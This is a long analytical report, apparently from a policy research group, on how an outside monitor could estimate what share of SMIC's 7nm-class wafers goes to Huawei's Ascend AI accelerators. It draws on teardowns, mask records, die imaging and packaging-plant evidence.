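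The effect is larger when production is growing. Epoch AI estimates Ascend output at 800,000 chips in 2025 and 1.5 million in 2026. If that growth were smooth and continued at the same rate, SMIC would start about 30 per cent more Ascend wafers in 2026 than went into the chips finished that year. A monitor who divided 2026 chips by 2026 capacity would therefore understate the AI share. If SMIC switched wafers back to phone chips, the same method would overstate the share for several months.

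### What the 910C teardowns can prove

Teardowns can show where the dies in a particular Ascend chip came from. TechInsights took apart multiple samples of the 910C and concluded that TSMC had made the dies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025), which reports this for at least some of Huawei's leading Ascends.

According to *华为昇腾910C芯片被曝使用台积电、三星和SK海力士的先进组件*, a forum repost of Bloomberg's reporting, TSMC said that the dies appeared to be ones TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, and that it had since halted manufacturing and shipments of that chip. If TSMC is right, Huawei was packaging old stock, and a new accelerator in 2025 could contain year-old silicon. But a monitor can't infer from this what SMIC was making in the meantime.

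In a December 2025 letter, the House Select Committee on China (2025) cited the teardown as evidence that Huawei's flagship chip "was not made in China", and doubted that China could produce the 910C at scale, or at all. TechPowerUp quotes SemiAnalysis as writing that TSMC made the "vast majority" of 910B and 910C dies. SemiAnalysis had also estimated how many dies TSMC supplied, so its claim does not depend on teardowns alone. But TSMC dies could account for a large share of the chips on sale even if SMIC was also making many dies, provided SMIC's were going into storage.

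The number of samples limits what a teardown can show about a whole year. Suppose a monitor buys five 910Cs at random and finds TSMC dies in all of them. If half of all 910Cs had SMIC dies, the chance of that result would be 1 in 32, so the monitor could fairly confidently reject a SMIC share of 50 per cent. A share of 40 per cent would give the same result about 8 per cent of the time, which is too often to rule out. In general, if all n samples come from TSMC, the largest SMIC share that a monitor cannot reject at the usual 95 per cent confidence level is:

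1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This gives 45 per cent for five samples, 26 per cent for ten and 5 per cent for sixty. The two dies in one 910C probably come from the same foundry, so a monitor should count each package as one sample.

Purchased samples are rarely random, however. A laboratory buys whatever it can get, perhaps from one reseller and one production batch. Early samples are also likely to differ from later ones, because Huawei would eventually run out of TSMC dies, which Patel and colleagues expected to happen by about June 2026. To estimate SMIC's share for a year, a monitor would need samples from several buyers in every quarter, with packaging dates. Even then, the estimate would cover only the chips Huawei packaged that year, not dies in storage.

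A single SMIC-made die in an Ascend would settle whether SMIC supplies the product, but it would say almost nothing about the volume.

### Why the published estimates differ

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the US Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that Huawei's production capacity for Ascend chips that year would be "at or below 200,000", according to the Reuters story *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) gave the figure as 200,000, which made an upper limit sound like a best guess. Kessler added that the US should not take false comfort from the figure.

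Later figures for Huawei's Ascend chips in 2025 are about four times the earlier figure of 200,000. Patel and colleagues expected 805,000 units, IDC counted about 812,000 and Epoch AI estimates 800,000. Because these three figures nearly agree, it is hard to believe that Huawei shipped only 200,000.

Kessler may have meant chips that Huawei could make with newly produced Chinese dies. In that case, the remaining 600,000 or so could have come from the TSMC stock, and both figures could be right. Even under that reading, Patel and colleagues call 200,000 "significantly off the mark" because SMIC could exceed it with a small part of its capacity. Shipment data cannot settle the question because a count of finished chips doesn't distinguish SMIC's dies from TSMC's.

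For anyone monitoring SMIC, the gap between the estimates is wider in wafers than in chips. If all 200,000 chips were 910Cs with SMIC dies, making them would take about 2,000 wafers a month. The 2.5 million dies that Patel and colleagues expected from SMIC would take five times as many.

The forecasts for 2026 also vary. Particle News' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips* summarises a Bloomberg report on Huawei's plans. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts shipments for the whole Chinese industry. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) quoted an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, in units of Nvidia's B300 accelerator.

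| Source | Forecast of Huawei's output in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | Fewer than 1 million Ascends without more foreign HBM |
| Bloomberg, via Particle News | About 600,000 910Cs, and up to 1.6 million dies across the Ascend series |
| DIGITIMES | More than half of 2.123 million high-end cloud accelerators |
| Institute for Progress, via Feith | Equivalent of 62,000–160,000 B300s |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million Ascends |

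Memory explains most of the gap between the top and bottom rows. Patel and colleagues thought Chinese HBM would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs in 2026, and dismissed slower types of memory as unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei then released the 950PR, which probably uses slower memory and makes up half of Epoch AI's estimate. Without the 950PR, that estimate would be 750,000.

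The estimates also differ because they use different units. Bloomberg's 1.6 million dies would make at most 800,000 two-die accelerators, while Epoch AI's 1.5 million accelerators would require 3 million dies before any packaging losses. Epoch AI rates a B300 at 6.75 times the 4-bit performance of an Ascend 950. At that ratio, the Institute for Progress's range equals 420,000 to 1.1 million Ascend 950s, though the institute may have used a different conversion.

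DIGITIMES seems to define its category more narrowly than IDC. Its forecast of 136 per cent growth in 2026 implies that Chinese companies shipped about 900,000 high-end accelerators in 2025. IDC counted 1.65 million cards that year, so almost half of them would fall outside the high-end category. A monitor who combined one firm's total with the other's market shares would get a meaningless wafer estimate.

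The estimates are not all independent, either. Epoch AI notes that its estimate of 1.5 million closely matches a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expected to ship. But the 750,000 950PRs in its total come from another press report of Huawei's plans, so the two figures may be partly based on the same company targets, and both will be too high if Huawei misses them.

### Adding phones and accelerators together

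A monitor can estimate the AI share without relying on SMIC's uncertain wafer total by adding up the wafers that known products need. At 0.2 defects per cm², the Kirin devices of 2026 need 9,300 to 16,000 wafers a month. The Ascend 950 series needs 3,500, Cambricon's Siyuans need 2,000 to 3,900, and the 910C needs between zero and 4,300. AI chips therefore account for 25 to 56 per cent of the wafers used for known products.

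This range is much narrower than the one from subtraction, but it depends on little else running on the lines. The known products add up to between 15,000 and 28,000 wafers a month. If SMIC processes about 20,000, as Nikkei's sources suggested, these products could account for all of its production. If it processes 60,000, at least 32,000 wafers a month are unaccounted for.

Some of those wafers may not exist, because the 60,000 is a forecast of capacity, not a count of production. Others could carry chips that nobody has taken apart, or accelerators from companies whose foundry is unknown. In the extreme case, if 32,000 wafers a month carried Ascend 950 compute dies, they would supply about 12 million accelerators a year before packaging losses, eight times Epoch AI's estimate for all Ascends. Huawei has far too little memory for that many, and paying for them would make little commercial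 sense. But SMIC could still make dies to be stockpiled, and those would not appear in shipment figures.

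## What would mask sets reveal?

Phone sales and accelerator estimates don't account for tens of thousands of SMIC's wafers a month, mostly because nobody outside the company knows which chips are on them. SMIC's masks would be more direct evidence. A fab cannot print an Ascend die without the masks for that die, and its computers normally record every use of a mask.

### From layout file to plates

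A designer sends the foundry a layout file, a drawing of every shape on every layer of the chip. The foundry's software splits the tightest layers into several patterns for multi-patterning, then distorts the shapes slightly so they print correctly through the scanner's lenses. An electron-beam machine writes each pattern onto a coated quartz plate about 15 cm square. The scanner shrinks the pattern by a factor of four, so a full exposure field of 26 by 33 mm takes up 104 by 132 mm of the plate.

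SMIC does not publish the number of masks in an N+3 set, but Ahmad and Wagner's cross-sections of the Kirin 9030 imply at least 31 for the wiring alone. They found 14 layers of metal, with 13 layers of vertical connections between them, and each of these 27 layers needs at least one mask. In the four lowest metal layers, the wires repeat every 32.5 to 44 nm. Multi-patterning prints these wires as long lines, and cutting the lines to length normally takes at least one extra mask per layer, which adds four. TSMC's first 7nm process, which also did without EUV, is commonly said to use a little over 80 masks in total. N+3 has tighter wiring in its lowest layers, so it may need more.

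Industry estimates usually put the price of a 7nm-class mask set above $10 million, which is a serious expense for a small design firm but less so for Huawei. If a set costs $15 million and Huawei uses it to make all 2.14 million compute dies it needs for the Ascend 950 series in 2026, the masks add about $7 to the cost of each die. The price would not stop a customer of that size from buying a second set and keeping it out of its records.

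SMIC has long run its own mask shop in Shanghai. The shop is the most likely source of its 7nm-class mask sets, since mask data contain process details that a foundry would rather not send to a supplier. SMIC has not confirmed this, and China also has independent mask makers.

### Which masks identify the product?

Some masks in a set are far more useful than others for identifying a chip. Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC prints the fins of the Kirin 9030 as one regular grid across the whole die, under both logic and memory, then cuts away the unwanted parts. If so, the first fin mask would be almost uniform stripes, and the same mask for an Ascend on N+3 could look nearly identical under a microscope.

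Clear differences begin with the masks that cut the fins and gates and continue through the wiring, but a small sample of even these masks could mislead a monitor. Ahmad and Wagner found only one library of logic cells in the Kirin 9030, with cells of the same height in all three types of processor core. If Huawei used that library for an Ascend, a tiny patch of logic from either chip would look much the same. A monitor also couldn't use the top two metal layers to tell the N+2 process from N+3, because their wires repeat every 1,920 and 4,600 nm on both.

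The monitor therefore needs to see how the blocks are arranged across the whole die. This takes little magnification, because everything on the plate is four times its final size. The 910B's compute die would cover about 85 by 125 mm of the plate, and its 25 AI cores would appear as a repeated block. The plate also shows how many dies the scanner prints at once.

### Exposure fields

The largest exposure field has an area of 858 mm². It can hold one 910C compute die of 665 mm² or, if the dies have suitable proportions, two Ascend 950 compute dies of 400 mm² each or six Kirin 9030s of 140 mm² each. Two 400 mm² dies fit if each measures, for example, 25 by 16 mm, but only one fits if they measure 20 by 20 mm. Six Kirins fit if each is no larger than 13 by 11 mm, but only four fit if they are square.

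Dividing the wafer's area, about 70,700 mm², by the area each exposure prints gives a rough number of exposures per layer. The actual number is somewhat higher because the scanner also exposes incomplete fields at the wafer's edge.

| Dies in each exposure | Area printed | Exposures per layer |
|---|---|---|
| One 910C die | 665 mm² | 106 |
| Two Ascend 950 dies | 800 mm² | 88 |
| One Ascend 950 die | 400 mm² | 177 |
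| Six Kirin 9030 dies | 840 mm² | 84 |
| Four Kirin 9030 dies | 560 mm² | 126 |

If each field is filled as fully as possible, an Ascend 950 wafer needs only 5 per cent more exposures than a Kirin wafer. Changing the proportions of the Kirin die could raise its exposure count by half, to more than the 910C needs. The count depends mainly on how fully the dies fill the field, so a monitor who had only that number could easily confuse the products.

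### Turning mask records into wafer counts

Fabs label each plate with a code. When a scanner loads one, the production software typically records the plate, the box of wafers, the recipe and the time. To count the wafers for a design, a monitor can choose a layer that each wafer goes through once and use the records for its mask:

wafers = exposures with that mask / exposures per wafer

If SMIC's scanners made 308,000 exposures in a month with one Ascend 950 mask, at 88 exposures per wafer, they processed 3,500 wafers. That is about as many as the 950 series should need at 0.2 defects per cm².

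The count needs a few corrections. When a layer prints badly, the fab can strip the resist and expose the wafer again, which adds exposures without adding wafers. High-volume products may have duplicate masks for the same layer, so the monitor has to add their exposures together. Exposures of the first mask in the set show how many wafers are entering production, while exposures of the last show how many are nearly finished, having started months earlier.

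After making these corrections, the monitor can calculate the AI share from the wafer counts for each design. The result does not depend on yield, phone sales or the number of dies in storage, which complicate outside estimates.

A large mask set also makes records somewhat harder to falsify. With about 80 masks per design, the monitor has about 80 counts of the same wafers, which should agree except for scrapped wafers and the delay between layers. Someone hiding 1,000 Ascend wafers would have to remove them from every layer's records, on the right dates. Software could do this, but it would be much harder than editing a single total.

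### Missing masks and missing records

Consistent records can still leave out a whole product. To rule this out, a monitor would need an inventory of every plate, including spares and those away for cleaning or repair. An undeclared set is easy to hide, since 80 plates would fit in a cupboard. The mask shop's records could help reveal one. Writing a plate for one of the finest layers can take an electron-beam machine many hours, so an extra set would leave a noticeable gap in the machine's schedule, but those records wouldn't show plates made by another shop.

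The scanners provide another check, because their light sources keep a running count of pulses for maintenance. A monitor could compare the scanners' total use with the use that declared products account for. If SMIC processes 20,000 7nm-class wafers a month and each goes through a scanner 80 times, the scanners handle 1.6 million wafer passes a month. If declared products account for only 1.4 million, the remaining 200,000 passes would be enough for 2,500 undeclared wafers.

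Test wafers, repeated exposures and older products on the same scanners would make the comparison less accurate. An error of 5 per cent would equal 1,000 wafers a month if SMIC processes 20,000, but 3,000 if it processes 60,000. The larger error is nearly as many wafers as the whole Ascend 950 series uses, so the scanner check could reveal a large hidden programme but might miss one the size of Huawei's main AI product.

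The records also have to cover both of the linked SMIC fabs that Patel and colleagues describe. If SMIC exposed some of a design's layers in each building, the records from one would show the design with layers missing, but a product made entirely in the unmonitored building would not appear in them at all.

Finally, the monitor has to connect each mask set to a product. SMIC or its customer chooses the code on a plate, so a set labelled as a phone processor could print any chip. The most reliable method is for a laboratory to photograph a die from a phone or server on sale, so that the monitor can compare the arrangement of its blocks with the pattern on the plates. The monitor cannot do this for a product that has not yet reached the market.

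### Shared and revised masks

Foundries often put several customers' designs on one mask set to share the cost of prototypes. These runs produce few dies for each customer, so they hardly affect the AI share. Mixing products in volume production would matter more. One exposure field could hold an Ascend 950 die and three Kirin 9030s, for a total of 820 mm², if their shapes allowed. A monitor who counted those wafers as AI would attribute all their silicon to accelerators, although accelerators would make up only 49 per cent of the die area. Huawei has little commercial reason to do this, because it would tie phone production to accelerator production, but a monitor should divide any mixed wafers by die area.

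Some low-volume mask sets use fewer plates by putting several layers of one design on each. If a plate carries four layers, the scanner uses it four times on every wafer. One wafer would then look like four in a log that doesn't record which part of the plate the scanner used.

When designers revise a chip to fix an error, they often replace only a few wiring masks and keep the rest. A monitor who counted wafers by one of the replaced masks would see one product stop and another begin, but counting by an unchanged fin mask would show a single product throughout. The monitor therefore needs a record of which masks each version uses.

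The same masks can also serve several products. The 950PR and 950DT share a compute die, so mask records cannot separate them. This doesn't matter for calculating the AI share, because both are accelerators, but it would matter if a die were used in both servers and cars.

### What TSMC knew about Sophgo's chip

Whoever holds a chip's masks may not know what the chip is. The strongest public test of this is TSMC's work for Sophgo, a Chinese design firm affiliated with the mining-equipment company Bitmain. The House Select Committee on China says that in 2023 and 2024 Sophgo ordered roughly $500 million worth of wafers as if for its own products, then diverted them to Huawei.

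Huawei obtained about 2.9 million dies this way. If they were the size of the 910B's compute die and the yield was 70 per cent, TSMC used about 52,000 wafers, at just under $10,000 each. That is close to commonly quoted prices for TSMC's 7nm wafers, so the published die count and dollar figure are consistent with each other. TSMC would have had the exact number of wafers in its production records, but it lacked the name of the real customer.

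TSMC had the layout file and could measure the die. TrendForce, citing the Financial Times, reports that TSMC had also made an earlier version of Huawei's chip before US sanctions. But Huawei had redesigned the compute die for the 910B, so comparing the new layout with the old one would not have produced an exact match.

Sophgo only had to order the Ascend 910's compute die from TSMC, because Huawei could have the package assembled elsewhere. In October 2024, Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* argued that Huawei could not possibly have sneaked so complex a design past TSMC through an intermediary. But the complexity it cited was that of the whole package, which combined an AI processor, an input-output die and four stacks of HBM.

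TechSpot's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine over chip* argues that TSMC could not have known the chip was going to Huawei, but should have been suspicious when a small company known mostly for its link to mining hardware ordered an expensive AI chiplet. Taiwan News reports that Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, also pointed out that the chips were designed for AI.

Sophgo's orders matched the TSMC die in the Ascend 910B, two people told Reuters in a story carried by The Edge Malaysia. The match came to light after TechInsights took apart a 910B, found the die and told TSMC before publishing the result, according to Asia Financial, which cites Reuters. One source said this prompted TSMC to notify the US Commerce Department about two weeks before the report of 23 October 2024.

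Fortune's *TSMC cuts off customer secretly funneling chips to Huawei* (2024) quotes Taiwan's economic ministry as saying TSMC had shipped nothing to the client since 11 October, which fits that sequence.

DIGITIMES gives TSMC more credit, reporting that TSMC contacted both the customer and the Commerce Department when the order first raised concerns. The accounts leave some doubt about whether the teardown or TSMC's own checks came first, but Huawei already had its dies either way. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, a SemiAnalysis report, adds that every 910B and 910C acquired by the US government, TechInsights and others contained TSMC dies.

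Sophgo denied ever doing business with Huawei. The Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping advanced AI chips to Chinese customers, Verdict reported, and investigated its work for Sophgo. South China Morning Post's *TSMC could face US$1 billion fine over chip* explains that a fine against TSMC could reach twice the value of the transactions, or $1 billion for $500 million of wafers. SemiAnalysis wrote as though the fine were settled, but the House Select Committee on China still called it "potential" in August 2026. The committee also says TSMC cut ties with other firms over similar concerns. The foundry due diligence rule followed in January 2025.

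TSMC's masks did not reveal who the customer was, but they could have revealed the type of chip. A monitor who found a large die full of matrix units on the masks would have counted the wafers as AI, whether the order came from Sophgo or Huawei. Relying on the product name in the order could have led to the same mistake TSMC made, so the mask pattern is better evidence, provided that someone is willing to examine it. TSMC had little commercial reason to question a paying customer, and SMIC would have even less reason to expose Huawei.

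### Comparing a die with its layout

A monitor could check whether a die matches its declared design by photographing it and comparing the images with the layout file. Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested this method in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* for finding hardware Trojans, malicious changes made to a chip during manufacture.

Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes a test on four chips, made on processes from 90 to 28 nm. The researchers could not alter the finished chips, so one team altered the layout files instead. Each chip then differed from its file in ten places. In four of them, the chip had a logic cell where the file showed only filler, and in the other six it had a different logic cell from the one in the file.

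A second team had to find the differences without knowing where they were. It milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layers with an electron microscope and aligned the pictures with the file. Software then looked for logic in the filler cells and compared every other cell with a reference picture of its type.

| Process | Cells checked | Area | Differences found | False alarms | Imaging time |
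|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.09 mm² | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.85 mm² | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.05 mm² | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.96 mm² | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 differences. The three they missed were all replaced cells on the 28 nm chip, where a speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells.

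In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same pictures. They compared the positions of the vertical connections in each cell, after averaging many copies of the cell to remove noise, and missed none of the differences. They also had fewer false alarms on every chip except the 65 nm one. However, on all four processes they found pairs of cells that do different things but look the same in the pictures. Most were logical opposites, such as a gate that inverts a signal and one that passes it on unchanged. Such pairs were more common on the smaller processes, and the researchers used them to design a processor back door that the inspection could not detect. They concluded that the problem lay largely in the cell libraries, so sharper pictures alone might not solve it.

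This weakness matters much less for measuring the AI share. A saboteur may need to change only a few cells among millions, but a false declaration about the product would leave a large part of the die different from the declared file. If SMIC declared an Ascend as a Kirin, almost every part of the die would differ. A more careful cheat might add matrix units to a real phone design. If these changed a tenth of the die's area, a monitor who checked 29 small patches at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that had changed.

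Checking patches would also be much faster. At the speed of the 28nm test, one microscope would need seven months to photograph a whole Kirin 9030 and almost three years for a 910C compute die. Twenty-nine patches, each 0.1 mm square, would take about 11 hours. A 7nm-class chip needs finer pictures, and halving the width of each pixel would raise the time for the patches to about two days. Neither study tested anything smaller than 28nm, so the error rates at 7nm are unknown, but a monitor looking for large differences could tolerate many more errors than someone looking for a Trojan.

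The test destroys the die, but the monitor doesn't have to repeat it for every wafer. Dies from the same masks have the same pattern, so one confirmed die can identify all the wafers that the records link to its mask set. The monitor would still need occasional samples to check the records.

The layout file is harder to obtain, because designers guard it more closely than almost anything else. For a chip already on sale, the monitor can do without the file by comparing the die from the fab with one from a purchased product. For an unreleased chip, the monitor would need access to at least part of the file.

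## Does packaging separate phone chips from accelerators?

Masks and layout files show what a die is, but SMIC's customers have good reason to keep both secret. Packaging plants are less sensitive places to inspect. After a wafer leaves the fab, phone processors and accelerators go through different steps, and the finished packages differ so much in size that a monitor could tell most of them apart by eye. These differences are clear between the Kirin 9030 and the Ascend 910C, but less clear between two newer Huawei chips, the Ascend 950PR and the Kirin 9050 Pro.

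### Two routes after the fab

The Kirin 9030 sits face down on a substrate, a small circuit board inside the package that connects the chip's tightly spaced contacts to the more widely spaced ones on the phone's main board. Ahmad and Wagner found a thin organic sheet of wiring above the processor and a separate memory package on top of that. The wiring carries the memory's signals around the edge of the processor. In the Kirin 9030 Pro they opened, the memory package held 12 GB in two stacks of four dies.

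The processor and the memory dies are the only silicon in the package. The organic parts expand with heat about as much as the phone's main board does, which reduces warping. The processor also doesn't need the extra bandwidth that a silicon interposer would provide. But the organic sheet is also called an interposer, so a rule that defined accelerators as chips with an interposer would include this phone chip.

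The 910C needs far more connections than a phone chip. It has 128 GB of HBM in eight stacks of 16 GB. Each stack has 1,024 data lines, so more than 8,000 lines run between the memory and the logic dies. These lines run through a silicon interposer because silicon can carry much finer wiring than an ordinary organic substrate. To make the interposer, a packaging firm etches deep holes into a wafer, fills them with copper, adds wiring on top and grinds down the back until the copper shows. It then places the logic dies and memory stacks side by side on the interposer and mounts the assembly on a large substrate.

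An HBM stack covers roughly 110 mm². If a single interposer carries everything in a 910C, it needs at least 2,200 mm², more than two and a half exposure fields. The packaging firm would then have to join the patterns of several exposures to make it.

The two routes separate even before the dies are cut apart. A packaging plant first covers the whole wafer with tiny metal bumps, which later become the electrical contacts. Bumps that connect a phone processor to its substrate are typically about 100 µm apart, so a 140 mm² die has around 14,000 of them. Bumps that connect a die to a silicon interposer are often about 40 µm apart, so a 665 mm² die covered with them would have about 400,000. SJ Semiconductor's *2026 年半年度报告* (2026), the half-year report of a large Chinese packaging firm, gives a minimum spacing of 20 µm and up to several hundred thousand bumps on one chip, which is consistent with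 these figures. A monitor could see the difference between the two kinds of wafer with an ordinary microscope.

Accelerators also need different test equipment. Epoch AI estimates that a phone chip draws perhaps 10 W and an Ascend accelerator hundreds of watts, so an accelerator tester has to supply that power and remove the heat. SJ Semiconductor is developing test systems for 500 W and 1,200 W, which phone processors would not need.

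| Step | Kirin 9030 | Ascend 910C | When a monitor could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bumping | Bumps probably about 100 µm apart | Much finer bumps, probably about 40 µm apart | Before the wafer is cut |
| Interposer | Organic, above the processor | Silicon, below the logic and memory | Before or during assembly |
| Memory | 12 or 16 GB of mobile memory on top | 128 GB of HBM beside the logic | During assembly |
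| Substrate | Slightly larger than the die | Large enough for at least 2,200 mm² of silicon | When the plant receives its materials |
| Final test | About 10 W | Hundreds of watts | After assembly |

### Who packages the accelerators?

SJ Semiconductor is the strongest candidate for packaging the Ascend, although its public disclosures do not show whether it does this work. SMIC and JCET, another Chinese packaging firm, set it up as a joint venture in 2014. Its shares began trading in Shanghai on 21 April 2026, according to its listing announcement. The Star's *Why SJ Semiconductor matters in China’s race to build home-grown AI chips* (2026) reports that the research firm Gartner ranked it tenth among the world's packaging and testing companies in 2024, and fourth in China. The company describes itself as one of the earliest and largest producers of silicon-interposer packages in mainland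 China.

Its competitors include JCET and Tongfu. TrendForce reports that JCET is speeding up mass production of its own multi-die packaging for AI chips, and that Tongfu has gained experience through its work for AMD. Patel and colleagues describe both firms as building capacity to stack memory dies into HBM. One company could therefore stack the memory for an Ascend, another could add bumps to the logic wafer, and a third could assemble the package.

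Citing SJ Semiconductor's share prospectus, TrendForce reports that an unnamed "customer A" accounted for 40.56 per cent of the company's revenue in 2022 and 74.40 per cent in the first half of 2025, while multi-die packaging grew from 5.3 per cent of revenue to more than 56 per cent. Huawei fits this pattern well, since it designs both phone processors and accelerators and sells more AI chips than any other Chinese company. But customer A could also be a foundry that orders packaging for several designers.

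Customer A accounted for at least 54 per cent of the company's multi-die packaging revenue in the first half of 2025. The company's total revenue was RMB 3.18 billion, of which customer A paid about RMB 2.36 billion and all other customers paid RMB 810 million. Multi-die packaging brought in RMB 1.78 billion, so even if the other customers bought nothing else, customer A paid for the remaining RMB 970 million. Customer A's total spending exceeded all multi-die revenue by RMB 580 million, so it must have spent at least that much on other services, such as bumping, wafer testing or simpler packages.

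### Estimating accelerator output from revenue

An outside analyst needs the price of packaging one accelerator to estimate from revenue how many were packaged. If customer A is Huawei and SJ Semiconductor packaged every Ascend made in the first half of 2025, it packaged about 400,000, assuming output was even through the year. Customer A's multi-die spending was between RMB 970 million and 1.78 billion, so the price would be RMB 2,400 to 4,500 per chip, or roughly $350 to $650. This price would not include the logic dies, because SJ Semiconductor charges for processing wafers that its customers supply.

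In the first half of 2026, the company's multi-die revenue was RMB 1.83 billion. If all of it came from Ascends, it would pay for between 410,000 and 755,000 of them at the prices just calculated. The high figure is almost exactly half of Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million for the year. The low figure would mean that output hardly grew.

Multi-die revenue rose by only 2.6 per cent over the year, which is surprising if Ascend production was nearly doubling. The 950DT may explain part of the difference, since Epoch AI expected its mass production to start only in the second half of 2026. The 950PR may also have a cheaper package, or Huawei may have moved some work to another firm. SJ Semiconductor reports a shortage of key materials for multi-die packaging, which could have held back its output.

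The revenue category is also too broad to count as AI revenue, because it includes a type of stacked package that SJ Semiconductor already makes in volume for phones and wearables. The company doesn't report this product's revenue separately in its summary of results, so attributing the whole category to accelerators would overstate their number.

Planned capacity is even less useful for estimating output. A brokerage note by 陈 and 陈 (2025), *半导体材料跟踪点评*, repeats a local government announcement that two SJ Semiconductor projects would eventually process 80,000 wafers a month for bumping and 16,000 for multi-die packaging. The bumping figure is higher than any estimate of China's 7nm-class output in 2026, so much of that capacity must be for other chips. A wafer has room for about 18 interposers of 2,200 mm², so if all 16,000 multi-die wafers a month carried interposers that size, the two projects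 could supply about 3.5 million accelerators a year, more than twice Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei.

In May and June 2026, the company began building two more projects worth almost RMB 20 billion in total, including a Shanghai plant for chips with vertically stacked dies. An analyst could use these investments to judge how much packaging China expects to need, but not which products the plants will package.

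### From packages back to wafers

A monitor with access to a packaging plant could count accelerators directly. To convert that count into SMIC wafers, the monitor needs to know how many dies go into each package and how many are lost on the way:

wafers = packages × compute dies per package / (share surviving assembly × good dies per wafer)

Suppose a plant ships 100,000 accelerators in a month, 80 per cent of packages survive assembly, and SMIC's process has 0.2 defects per cm². If the accelerators are 910Cs, they required 100,000 × 2 / (0.8 × 21), or about 11,900 wafers. If they are Ascend 950s, they required only about 3,900, because each wafer yields 64 good dies instead of 21. A wafer estimate that didn't distinguish between the two models could therefore be wrong by a factor of three.

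Assembly losses matter less. Raising the survival rate from 75 to 90 per cent reduces the 910C result from 12,700 to 10,600 wafers. The plant also has counts of the packages it started and finished, so the monitor wouldn't have to guess the rate.

The bumping plant is a better place to count because the wafers arrive whole, so a monitor there could count accelerator wafers without knowing the yield or the assembly losses. Fabs also usually engrave a serial number near the edge of each wafer, which could help show whether it came from SMIC or another foundry. The origin matters for the 910 series because Huawei also used its stock of TSMC dies in those products. Once a plant has cut the wafer apart, the monitor has to rely on the plant's records to trace a die's origin.

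Counting at packaging firms works only if the monitor covers all of them. SJ Semiconductor sells bumping and wafer testing as separate services, so a customer can have wafers bumped there and packaged elsewhere. A monitor who added SJ Semiconductor's bumped wafers to the wafers calculated from JCET's finished packages could count the same wafers twice, and one who watched only SJ Semiconductor's assembly lines would miss wafers packaged elsewhere. Under US export rules, approved packaging firms already help attest to a chip's contents, but the rules don't provide a package count from firms in China.

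### Phone-type memory in the Ascend 950PR

HBM used to be one of the clearest signs of an accelerator, but Huawei's 950PR probably doesn't have it. Epoch AI thinks the chip's memory is closer to LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones, or is a custom type made by the Chinese memory company CXMT. The 950PR has 128 GB of memory, as much as the 910C, but half the bandwidth, at 1.6 TB/s. Huawei designed the chip for the early stage of inference, where slow memory does less harm because that stage needs a lot of arithmetic for each byte of memory traffic.

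CXMT also supplies memory for phones. Ahmad and Wagner found CXMT memory in some samples of the most expensive version of the Kirin 9030 and Samsung memory in others. If the 950PR uses a similar product, a monitor could not identify accelerators by the type or supplier of their memory.

Sales of phone-type memory wouldn't reveal the 950PR either. The 750,000 units in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 need 96 million GB of memory. Huawei is likely to sell about 55 million phones in China that year, which would need 660 million GB at 12 GB each. The accelerators would add only about 15 per cent to Huawei's purchases, and less to CXMT's total sales. An outside analyst could easily mistake this increase for growth in phone or PC sales.

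Phone and accelerator packages still differ greatly in memory bandwidth and capacity. The Samsung memory in the Kirin 9030 Pro transfers 9.6 billion bits per second on each data line. At that speed, the 950PR would need about 1,330 data lines to reach its 1.6 TB/s. A phone processor normally has 64, so one 950PR has about as much memory bandwidth as 21 phones. It also has more than ten times the Kirin 9030 Pro's memory capacity.

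The memory has about 1,330 data lines instead of more than 8,000, so it may not need a silicon interposer. The purported photograph of a 950PR supports this, since it shows the memory well away from the compute dies. The two compute dies still have to exchange data at high speed, so they could sit on a silicon interposer or be connected by a small silicon bridge. A teardown would show whether either is present, but Epoch AI had only the photograph.

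Silicon interposers may become less common even in accelerators with HBM. SJ Semiconductor is making trial quantities of packages with organic interposers, whose wires can be as narrow as 2 µm. It has also developed packages that connect dies with small silicon bridges and can be as large as six exposure fields. It intends both types for future AI chips, among other products. If Huawei adopts them, its accelerators and phone processors could both have organic interposers, and a monitor would have to tell them apart by size and wiring instead of material.

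### Advanced bonding in the Kirin 9050 Pro

Phone packages are changing too, because of LogicFolding, Huawei's die-stacking method. It bonds two dies face to face by pressing tiny copper pads on one against matching pads on the other, without solder. The pads can be much closer together than solder bumps, so a signal can cross between the dies almost as if it were moving between two layers of wiring.

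The first chip of this kind, Huawei's Kirin 9050 Pro, is already on sale. Huawei unveiled it on 7 September 2026 in a tri-fold phone, according to Caixin's *Huawei Unveils First Mass-Produced Logic-Folding Chip in New Tri-Fold Phone* (2026). Huawei used the chip again in the Mate 90 series on 1 October, but only in the expensive versions. Chu (2026), in *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones*, reports that the Mate 90 has a Kirin 9030 and the Mate 90 Pro a Kirin 9035. The Pro Max, which has the stacked chip, costs 9,499 yuan. That price suggests most of Huawei's phones will have ordinary packages for now.

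Bùi reports in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* that the video channel Geekerwan had a laboratory cut through a Kirin 9050 Pro. The cross-section showed two dies joined by copper bonding, with the computing die on top and a die holding cache and input-output circuits below. Geekerwan assigns the dies to N+3 and N+2, which agrees with the earlier reading of Kurnal's photographs, but neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed the processes.

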